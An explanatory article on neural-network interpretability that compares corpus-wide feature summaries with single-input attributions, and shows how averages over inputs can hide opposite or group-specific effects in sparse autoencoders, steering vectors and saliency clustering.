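# When corpus-wide feature summaries and single-input explanations disagree about a model's behavior

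## How the two kinds of explanation are made

Some explanations of a neural network describe what a part of it does across a large body of text or images, while others trace what caused one output on one input. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) calls these global and local explanations. In its medical example, a global explanation covers why a model assigns a condition to a whole set of patients, and a local explanation covers why it assigned the condition to a particular patient.

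The two kinds of explanation can conflict. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two internal features of a language model that both respond to green-related text and were both active when the model answered that grass is green. Suppressing one of them changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other changed nothing.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and each number is the output of one neuron. A language model takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to this list. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single position. Finally, the model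 gives every possible next token a score, called a logit.

Explaining individual neurons works in some cases, but many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have therefore turned to directions in the space of activations, each a weighted combination of many neurons. They call a direction a feature when they treat it as standing for one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), requires that a feature's activation both predict the presence of the concept and be causally relevant to it. Many disagreements between explanations arise because most experiments test only one of these requirements.

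One proposed cause of polysemanticity is superposition. A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example with three features in two dimensions, represented as arrows of length one set 120 degrees apart. They read a feature back by projecting the activation onto its arrow and replacing any negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU).

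- If only the first feature is present, at strength $t$, the projections are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. ReLU removes the two negative values and the reading is exact.
- If the first two are present together at strength $t$, each projection is $t - t/2$, so both features read at half their true strength.
- If all three are present equally, the arrows cancel. The activation is zero, and no decoder of any kind can tell it from an empty input.

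The scheme works because most concepts are absent from most inputs. A corpus consists mainly of easy cases, and an average over it will look good, while one odd prompt with an unusual mix of concepts may be exactly where the reading fails. (Polysemantic neurons can also arise without any overlap. Rotate two perpendicular features by 45 degrees and each neuron responds to both, although no information is lost.)

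### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that researchers train on a model's activations in order to recover such directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the company Anthropic. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes a strength $f_i(x)$ for every feature $i$ in the dictionary, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

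$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the encoder's learned weights and offset for feature $i$, $d_i$ is the direction of the feature, and $b$ is a constant offset. Training minimizes

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

averaged over many activations. The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction. The second penalizes total feature activity, so that the SAE explains each activation with few features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

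The largest of the three dictionaries had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature in this dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in images and in text in many languages. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so the features missed up to 35% of it. The training objective has no term for what the model later does with $x$, so $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly a pattern is present but doesn't guarantee that later layers use it.

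### Describing a feature across a corpus

An SAE computes how strongly each feature activates but doesn't describe what the feature represents. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* showed how to automate such descriptions by having GPT-4 write an explanation for each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons. SAE researchers adopted this method, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a typical version.

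The researchers take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web text, and record the feature's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They keep the 20 fragments with the highest activations, called the top-activating examples, and give five of them to GPT-4, which writes a label describing when the feature activates. Another model, GPT-3.5, then uses the label to predict the feature's activation on each token of a scoring set, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. The scoring set has only 640 tokens, and it mixes strongly activating fragments with random ones because a purely random sample of that size would probably include high activations for only the most common features.

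Researchers call this score "simulation", and they have added others that take less compute. For detection, a model reads the label and sorts whole passages into those that activate the feature and those that do not. For fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a label that names the right tokens but omits their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Another score, purity, measures whether high activations occur only where the concept is present.

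*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies for feature labels of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, with precision tending to exceed recall. Text that fits a label usually activates the feature, but the feature also activates on a fair amount of text that doesn't fit. This happens because the labeling model is given the strongest activations, while the scoring set includes weaker ones. Templeton and colleagues observed the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are nearly all on references to the bridge, while the weaker ones include references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

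The scores are also less precise than their decimal places suggest. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored features of two language models while varying the corpus, the random draw of examples, the labeling model and the wording of the label. The random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on the smaller model, while the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7%. Average scores held fairly steady, but for simulation, detection and purity, the ten best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as would be expected by chance. A high score for one feature from a single run is therefore weak evidence.

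All of these scores test whether a label predicts activation, not whether the feature influences behavior in the way its label suggests. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested OpenAI's neuron labels for both, and even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates and little or no causal effect. SAE features can do much better. Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by changing a feature's activation while the model was running. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. However, they had picked that feature for its clear interpretation, and forcing an activation far above the normal range shows what a feature can do, not what it does on an ordinary prompt.

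### Scoring a concept for a whole class

Labeling starts with a feature and involves looking for a concept that matches it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that starts with a concept instead, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). An analyst chooses a concept, such as "striped", and tests whether it matters to an image classifier's decisions about zebras.

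The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations at some layer. The vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing toward the striped side, is the concept vector $v_C$. For each zebra picture $x$ the analyst then computes a directional derivative, the rate at which the zebra logit $h_k$ changes when the activation $a(x)$ moves a tiny distance along $v_C$:

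$$S_C(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v_C$$

The TCAV score is the fraction of the pictures $X_k$ in the class for which this number is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_C(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

A score of 0.9 would mean that a slight push toward "striped" raises the zebra logit on 90% of zebra pictures. The score uses only the sign of each effect, so a weak effect counts as much as a strong one. Any random set of pictures also yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discard a concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

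Feature labels and TCAV scores are both corpus-wide summaries, but a label summarizes many activations, while a TCAV score summarizes many sensitivities. Each sensitivity $S_C(x)$ is already a small single-input explanation.

### Tracing one output back to its causes

The cheapest single-input explanation multiplies a gradient by an activation. Templeton and colleagues take the difference between the logits of two candidate answers and compute its gradient $g$ with respect to the activation vector. The attribution of feature $i$ is then

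$$f_i(x)\,(g \cdot d_i)$$

which estimates how much of the difference would vanish if the feature were switched off. The estimate assumes that the model responds in a straight line between the feature's present value and zero.

Suppose a feature labeled "the color green" has the strongest activation on some prompt, 4.0, but the gradient along its direction is 0. Its attribution is 4.0 × 0 = 0. Another feature, with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 2, gets an attribution of 1. The first feature's label may be accurate, since green is present in the prompt, but by this measure the feature contributes nothing to the answer.

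However, a zero gradient has two possible causes. Either nothing that leads to the answer uses the feature's direction on this prompt, or the feature's effect has leveled off. For example, the feature might raise the answer's logit one-for-one with its activation up to 1, then have no further effect. At an activation of 4.0, the gradient is zero, so gradient times activation is also zero, even though removing the feature would lower the logit by 1.

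Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), is a remedy for this. It adds up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$, so that the attribution of part $i$ of the input to the output $F$ is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The baseline could be a black picture for images, or an embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token) of all zeros for text. The attributions of all the parts sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In the leveled-off example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first quarter of the path and 0 afterwards, so the attribution is 4 × ¼ = 1, the correct amount. However, the attributions depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a black picture, every black pixel receives an attribution of exactly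 zero because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, even if the blackness identifies the object.

In ablation, the researcher sets the feature to zero, runs the model again and records how the output changes. This method doesn't use gradients.

| Measurement | If nothing reads the feature | If the response has leveled off |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 0 | 1 |
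| Ablation (loss in the logit) | 0 | 1 |

Ablation needs a fresh run for every feature at every position, so researchers often use attribution to shortlist candidates. In the case studies of Templeton and colleagues, attribution and ablation effects had a correlation of 0.8. One of their prompts asks for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, so the model must get from Bryant to California to Sacramento. The five features with the largest ablation effects represent Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, his team. When the prompt asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. On the original prompt, the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active and the California feature the 97th. Three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared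 with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution. The most active features can therefore be a poor guide to what produced the answer. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and the method found less revealing features on other prompts.

### Attribution graphs

The methods so far assign each feature one number. An attribution graph also shows which features influenced which others on the way to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds such graphs with transcoders instead of SAEs. An SAE reconstructs an activation, whereas a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output using sparse features (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

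Replacing every MLP with the transcoder that imitates it gives a replacement model, built from features with readable labels. This model only roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model agreed with the original about the most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt and add fixed error terms for whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct. They also freeze the attention patterns (which positions each attention head draws on) and the denominators that the model uses to rescale its activations. The local model reproduces the original's output exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for the given input, because the error terms are computed from that input.

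Freezing makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear, so the arithmetic becomes simple. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the gradient of the target's input with respect to it. This is gradient times activation again, applied at every step, and the edges that arrive at a feature add up to its input before the activation threshold. A strongly active feature whose weights toward the answer are all near zero has almost no influence in the graph, whatever its label.

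The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph for this prompt has three main paths. In each path, features for one of the words "Digital", "Analytics" or "Group" feed features that promote that word's initial, and these feed others that promote the whole acronym. The full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and losing 20% of the behavior explained. They then test the pruned graph by intervening in the original model. Influence between features in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one. This is good support for the method but leaves room for mistakes, including any that the frozen attention patterns hide.

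The corpus-wide counterpart of such a graph is a capability circuit, a minimal set of components that reproduces a behavior across a dataset of prompts. Barez and colleagues distinguish capability circuits from query-level circuits, which explain the answer to one prompt.

### Why the two accounts disagree

A conflict between a corpus-wide summary and a single-input explanation can have any of three sources.

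The two kinds of explanation may cover different inputs. In a graph for the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that fires on Jordan's name but fires more strongly on the word "synergy". A label based on the feature's top-activating examples could well be "synergy", which would fairly describe its strongest activations but be useless for this prompt. The same mismatch occurs whenever a prompt is rare in the corpus, or when someone uses a graph for one prompt to make a claim about thousands.

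The two kinds of explanation may measure different quantities, with corpus-wide summaries measuring a feature's activation and single-input explanations measuring its effect. The Lakers feature and the "green" features are examples. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The first level claims only that information is present in an activation, and the fifth is the first to claim that changing the feature itself, by ablation or steering, changes the model's behavior. A feature that fires when something is present is a detector, and one that changes the behavior when researchers ablate or steer it is a causal handle. Many features are both. When a feature is only a detector, its label and its zero attribution are both correct.

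The two explanations can also disagree because one of them is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues mistakenly concluded from corpus examples that one arithmetic feature meant "the sum ends in 5". When they plotted its activations over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they found that it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the mistaken one fits 27 + 38. The single-input explanation can also be wrong, as happens with gradient times activation when a response has leveled off.

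To find the source of a disagreement, a researcher can first check whether the feature's label holds on inputs similar to the disputed one. If the feature fires on something else there, the two explanations cover different inputs. If the label holds, the researcher can ablate the feature on the disputed input. If the output doesn't change, the feature is probably a detector, and neither explanation needs correcting. If the output changes even though the attribution was zero, the attribution was wrong. These checks are less conclusive in practice, because ablation can push a model into a state that no real input produces, and a single disagreement may have more than one source.

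## Averages that hide opposite effects

A corpus-wide summary can conflict with single-input explanations even when it is their average. This happens whenever a feature pushes the output one way on some inputs and the opposite way on others, even if the labels and attributions are correct.

Let $a(x_i)$ be the attribution of a feature on input $x_i$. The mean attribution over $N$ inputs is

$$\bar{a} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a(x_i)$$

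Suppose a feature's attribution is +2 on half of the inputs and −2 on the other half. The mean is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0. A researcher who sees only the mean would conclude that the feature does nothing, although it moves the output by 2 on every input.

Suppose the attribution is +0.1 on 99% of the inputs and −10 on the remaining 1%. The mean is 0.099 − 0.1 = −0.001, which has the wrong sign for 99% of the inputs and is too small in magnitude by a factor of 10,000 for the other 1%.

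One remedy is to average the absolute values $|a(x_i)|$. Another is to report the variance or standard deviation alongside the mean.

| Attribution | Mean | Mean absolute value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 on every input | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| +2 on half, −2 on half | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| +0.199 on every input | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |
| +0.1 on 99%, −10 on 1% | −0.001 | 0.199 | 1.005 |
| +1.005 on half, −1.005 on half | 0 | 1.005 | 1.005 |

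The mean absolute value shows that the feature matters in the second row, but it discards the direction of the effect, so the first two rows look the same. It also can't separate a weak effect on every input from a rare, very strong one (the third and fourth rows). The standard deviation can. But the last two rows have almost the same mean and the same standard deviation, even though one is an even split and the other a rare exception. A histogram of the attributions would distinguish all five rows.

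Counting signs can also hide opposite effects. A concept that helps on half of a class's pictures and hurts on the other half would get a TCAV score of 0.5, so TCAV would discard it along with the meaningless concepts, however strong the two effects were.

Methods that search a model for important components face the same choice. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, study activation patching, in which a researcher replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on a reference prompt and records how the output changes. They define a component's contribution as the absolute value of the mean change, which lets opposite changes cancel. Their fast estimate of it takes the absolute value on each prompt first and averages afterwards, to make such cancellation less likely. They also measure how much cancels:

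$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i a(x_i)\right|}{\sum_i |a(x_i)|}$$

This ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. For the two worked examples it is 1 and 0.995.

Opposite effects can also cancel within a single prompt, so even a single-input score may hide them. Automatic methods often add up a component's scores over all token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) illustrates how an important connection between two components can then rank as the least important, because its scores at different positions have opposite signs and cancel out.

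### Flat curves in statistics

Statisticians met this problem before researchers began to study the insides of language models. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one predictor. The analyst sets that predictor, $x_S$, to the same value for every case in the data, leaves each case's other predictors $x_{Ci}$ as they are, and averages the predictions:

$$\hat{f}_S(x_S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{f}(x_S, x_{Ci})$$

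Repeating this for many values of $x_S$ gives a curve. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, show how misleading the curve can be. They generated 1,000 cases from the equation

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbb{1}_{X_3 \ge 0} + \text{noise}$$

with each predictor spread evenly between −1 and 1. The term $\mathbb{1}_{X_3 \ge 0}$ is 1 if $X_3$ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. When $X_3$ is negative, $Y$ falls by 5 for each unit of $X_2$, and when $X_3$ is positive, it rises by 5. Each happens half of the time, so the average slope is zero. They fitted a standard machine-learning model to the data, and its partial dependence curve for $X_2$ was nearly flat, as if $X_2$ had no bearing on the prediction.

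An individual conditional expectation plot shows a separate curve for each case instead of averaging them. In place of the flat average line, it shows one group of rising lines and another group of falling lines.

Goldstein and colleagues found the same thing in real data when they trained a model to predict median home prices in Boston neighborhoods. The average curve for the age of the homes was largely flat, perhaps declining slightly. But some individual curves rose and others fell, and the differences between them reached about 14% of the full range of prices. The researchers colored the curves by number of rooms and found that predicted prices rose with age where homes had more rooms than the median, and fell with age where they had fewer.

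In this example, nearly all the curves were flat below an age of about 60, so the average described them well, but above 60 they diverged. Plotting the standard deviation of the slopes at each age shows where the curves diverge without anyone having to inspect each one. This helps with large datasets, where, as *VINE* (2019) points out, so many curves overlap that the interesting ones are hidden.

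### A feature that worked in one word order

Much research on language models uses a name-completion task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should answer "Mary". Including the answer, the names appear in the order Mary, John, John, Mary, or ABBA, where A is the correct name. If the sentence begins "When John and Mary went to the store" instead, the order is BABA. Datasets for the task usually mix the two orders. Kramár and colleagues found that opposite effects frequently cancel on this task.

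*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes an SAE feature that seemed quite important for the task, and causal tests on the whole dataset supported this. But when the researchers looked at where the feature activated, they found that it was involved only in BABA prompts.

The average misleads in this case even though no effects cancel. Suppose that ablating the feature lowers the logit by 1 on BABA prompts and has no effect on ABBA prompts. In an even mixture, the mean drop is 0.5, which is wrong for every prompt. If only a tenth of the prompts were BABA, the mean drop would be 0.1 for the same model. The average depends on the mix of prompts the researchers chose as well as on the feature. A significance test won't reveal the problem, because the mean drop really is above zero.

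The note gives no numbers for the feature, but later work makes the finding plausible. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt that a model completed correctly. The prompts covered both name orders (ABBA and BABA) and 15 wordings. When they grouped the circuits by overlap, those for GPT-2 Small split cleanly by name order, and the wording made no clear difference.

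Franco and colleagues also found a reason for the split. In BABA prompts the correct name is the second of the pair, and four attention heads mark it with a signal that an automatic labeler described as "second item in a parallel pair". A later head uses this signal to find the name and copy it to the answer. In ABBA prompts the correct name comes first, so the signal would point to the wrong person. The same later head still copies the name, but it uses different signals based on more general cues about sentence structure. The labeler is a language model, and the researchers treat its descriptions as suggestive.

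In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits grouped more by wording than by name order. A researcher who reports ABBA and BABA separately because of the GPT-2 results could therefore still average over the differences in wording that matter in Pythia.

### Steering vectors that push some examples the wrong way

Researchers often judge steering by its average effect. To make a steering vector for a behavior, they commonly collect multiple-choice questions $x$ in which one answer, $y^+$, shows the behavior and the other, $y^-$, doesn't. They record the model's activation $h$ for each answer and average the differences over the dataset $D$:

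$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D} \left[h(x, y^+) - h(x, y^-)\right]$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations should then make the behavior more likely. Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested this question by question in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), using 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They added between −1.5 and 1.5 times the vector and recorded the logit of the answer that shows the behavior minus the logit of the other answer. The slope of this difference against the multiplier is the steerability. If the slope is negative, the vector has the opposite of the intended effect, and they call the example anti-steerable.

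Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and on several datasets almost half of the examples were anti-steerable, meaning that steering moved them the wrong way. The averages gave little sign of this. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* reports that, on a dataset about belief in gun rights, the average rose smoothly with steering strength even though a significant fraction of individual examples were anti-steerable.

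The answer format explains part of this. The questions label their options A and B, and Tan and colleagues randomized which letter went with the behavior so that the vector wouldn't simply encode a letter. Even so, on many datasets the vector worked better when the behavior had one particular letter, which was A for some datasets and B for others. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", it also mattered which one went with the behavior.

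Such a bias can cancel out of the average. Suppose a vector has a true effect of +0.5 on the behavior and also pushes answers toward the letter B by 2. The slope is 2.5 on questions where B shows the behavior and −1.5 where A does. If the letters are balanced, the mean slope is +0.5, exactly the true effect, but half of the examples are anti-steerable. The mean correctly shows that the vector affects the behavior, but it doesn't predict what the vector will do on the next question.

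Answer format explained much of the variance on some datasets but little of it on others. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis posted publicly in 2026, Braun (2025) looked to the activations to explain the rest. Braun made steering vectors for 36 datasets with Llama-2-7b-Chat and measured the fraction of held-out examples that moved the wrong way. Two properties of the training examples predicted this fraction.

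The first is whether the individual differences $h(x, y^+) - h(x, y^-)$ point in similar directions. On the most steerable datasets, they mostly pointed in a similar direction to the steering vector, while on the least steerable ones they were scattered, and some were perpendicular to it. The steering vector is the average of these differences, so they can cancel before any steering takes place. If they point in different directions, their mean is short and represents few of them well.

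The second property is how well the vector's direction separates the activations for the two answers. Braun projects all the activations onto that direction and computes

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the means of the two groups and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are their variances. A larger $d'$ means less overlap, and it went with more reliable steering.

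Collecting more examples probably wouldn't help much, because for most datasets the vectors from 150 examples were already almost the same as those from 500. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent some behaviors. The results fit that conclusion, but they are correlations from one model released in 2023.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, describes a test that researchers can run before steering. The test applies the model's final output step to the activations at each earlier layer and counts how often the correct answer already ranks first. Across 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, the best layer's score predicted the strength of steering with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. For example, steering worked well for a place's continent and hardly at all for whether a number is odd or even. However, Billa measures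 steering strength with one number per concept, the change in the probability of the target answer. Researchers can therefore use the test to flag concepts that won't steer at all, but the published correlations don't show whether it can predict how many examples will go the wrong way. Braun's fraction of anti-steerable examples measures that directly.

### Grouping explanations before averaging them

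If the model handles some groups of inputs differently from others, one remedy is to find the groups and summarize each one separately. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) did this for image classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They explained each decision with a heat map that divides the classifier's score among the image's pixels.

Averaging the heat maps for ship images hides the differences between them. One heat map highlights the wheelhouse, another the sails and another the bow. The average highlights the center of the image, which reflects where photographers put ships but not how the classifier recognizes them.

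In the best-known case, Lapuschkin and colleagues studied an older type of classifier, based on Fisher vectors, that recognized horses with excellent accuracy on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For some of these photographs, the heat map highlighted the lower left corner instead of the horse. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag there, a line of text naming where the picture came from, and the classifier had learned to rely on it. The researchers confirmed this by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's decision, and adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained on the same photographs relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected it.

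Nobody can study thousands of heat maps by hand, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated the search. Their method, spectral relevance analysis or SpRAy, shrinks all the heat maps for a class to the same size and clusters them by similarity. It then looks for large gaps in the eigenvalues that the clustering produces, which indicate well-separated groups, and a person inspects the few groups that stand out. For horses it found four:

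- the horse and its rider
- a source tag in upright pictures
- a source tag in wide pictures
- hurdles and other surroundings typical of horseback riding

SpRAy also found a cluster of airplane pictures that the neural network recognized by their padding, which the researchers had added at the edges to make the pictures square. In airplane pictures, the padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had already gone through heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing that the network used the padding. Changing it strongly changed the network's output, which showed that the padding was a real cause.

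SpRAy compares heat maps by position, which is why source tags took up two of the four groups. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, point out that a watermark that moves from corner to corner would probably end up in several clusters. They propose Segment Attribution Tables, which group by meaning. A segmentation model first divides each picture into named parts, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". For a part $k$ made up of the pixels $P_k$, with $A_p$ the heat-map value at pixel $p$, the table records

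$$\bar{a}_k = \frac{1}{|P_k|}\sum_{p \in P_k} A_p$$

and then averages the absolute value of this number over all pictures in which the part appears.

To test the tables, Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras after placing watermarks in random corners of some of the zebra pictures. Once 15% of the training zebras had watermarks, the tables showed that the watermark strongly influenced the networks. But even at 25%, accuracy on test pictures with and without watermarks differed by only 3.6 percentage points. The difference grew to 50 points when the networks relied on the watermark completely.

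The 15% refers to the training pictures, but the researchers computed the tables on a test set in which every picture had a watermark. They therefore showed that the method can detect a weakly learned shortcut, but not that it can find one that is rare in the pictures being examined. They also put "watermark" on the list of parts themselves, so the table wouldn't have a row for an artifact that nobody had thought of.

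Grouping works in language models too. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) begin *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by showing why it's necessary. They mixed addition problems with problems that require recalling which object is in which box, and extracted a single circuit from the averaged attributions. They scored circuits by faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's behavior and 0 means it does no better than a model with the whole circuit ablated.

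| Circuit extracted from | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two tasks use different mechanisms, since neither task's circuit works for the other task. The mixed circuit scores well on both because it contains parts of each circuit. One cannot tell from its high score that it combines two mechanisms.

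Rai and colleagues therefore cluster the examples before averaging. For each example, they find the connections that account for 99% of the total attribution, then group examples that rely on similar connections. This method separated the tasks perfectly in all three mixtures they tried, without using task labels.

### What clustering still misses

Differences within one task are harder to find. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as name completion with two people and with three. In seven pairs, neither variant's circuit worked on the other, and clustering put the two variants into different groups every time. In the other 129 pairs, where at least one variant's circuit worked on the other, the clusters were not consistently more informative than a random division of the examples. In these tests, the researchers had to set the number of groups themselves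 because the automatic choice produced too many.

Their procedure can also miss opposite effects, because it records which connections have large attributions but not whether those attributions are positive or negative. If a connection contributed +2 on half of the examples and −2 on the rest, and everything else were equal, the procedure would put all the examples in one cluster. Segment Attribution Tables have a similar limit, because positive and negative pixel attributions within a part cancel before the method takes the absolute value. Hinns and Martens chose this so that parts with a consistent influence would rank above parts with mixed signals.

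Clusters can also suggest differences that aren't real. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports two circuits that shared only 54% of their combined connections but were almost interchangeable, with a transfer efficiency of 96.7%. For comparison, the researchers built a task in which the first token determines whether the model must look up the answer in the prompt or recall a memorized one. The circuits for these two routes shared only 21% of their connections, and the parts specific to one route didn't help on the other. A difference in structure is therefore a reason to suspect two mechanisms, and swapping the circuits tests whether there are two. The edits to the horse photographs served the same purpose.

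Small groups remain a problem for all of these methods. A behavior that appears in three examples out of 10,000 may not form a cluster of its own, and a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the sample can't form one at all. Any errors in the explanations being clustered also carry over into the results.

A researcher who tries enough ways of dividing a dataset will find one that seems to matter. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* recommends reporting the variance along with the mean, but warns that high variance can have many causes and that testing one explanation after another amounts to fishing for a result. One safeguard is to look for groups in half of the data and check them on the other half.

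### When the average is the right quantity

The average describes every input well if the feature's effect doesn't depend on the rest of the input. Goldstein and colleagues write the prediction in this case as a sum $g(x_S) + h(x_C)$, where $x_S$ is the predictor of interest and $x_C$ is the other predictors. The individual curves then all have the same shape as the average curve. The average alone can't show that this condition holds, so someone has to look at the individual curves at least once.

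Averaging also helps when inputs differ only because the measurements are noisy. If the errors are independent, the error of a mean over 100 inputs is a tenth of the error on one input. A researcher can tell noise from real differences by measuring the same inputs again, for example with different reference prompts. Noise will change between runs, but an example that is truly anti-steerable should remain so.

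An average is suitable when the question is about a total. For example, a company that plans to add a steering vector to every request may want to know how many more answers will be polite overall, even if some become ruder. It should average the change in outcomes, not the change in logits. In the example with +0.1 on 99% of inputs and −10 on 1%, the mean logit barely changes. But a change of 0.1 will rarely alter an answer, while a change of −10 often will, so nearly 10,000 answers in a million could change for the worse.

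## What a feature's label leaves out

A feature label is usually based on a few dozen pieces of text at most, so it can fit all of them and still be wrong about the next prompt. Sometimes the corpus is too narrow to show what else activates the feature. Sometimes the labeling model is given only the strongest activations, and the weaker ones follow a different pattern. The feature also sometimes doesn't activate on inputs that fit its label, which activating examples alone can't reveal.

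### The same neuron in different corpora

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) documents how narrow corpora can mislead people who interpret BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A neuron's activations can seem to encode a single, simple concept when they actually encode something far more complex. Someone who looks at a different corpus may find a different concept in the same neuron.

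The researchers attribute the illusion partly to the corpora, each of which covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences, and partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space. BERT turns a sentence into a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where sentences with similar meanings tend to lie close together. A neuron's activation is the point's position along one axis. In any one corpus, the sentences farthest along that axis are often close to each other, so they resemble each other and seem to share a concept.

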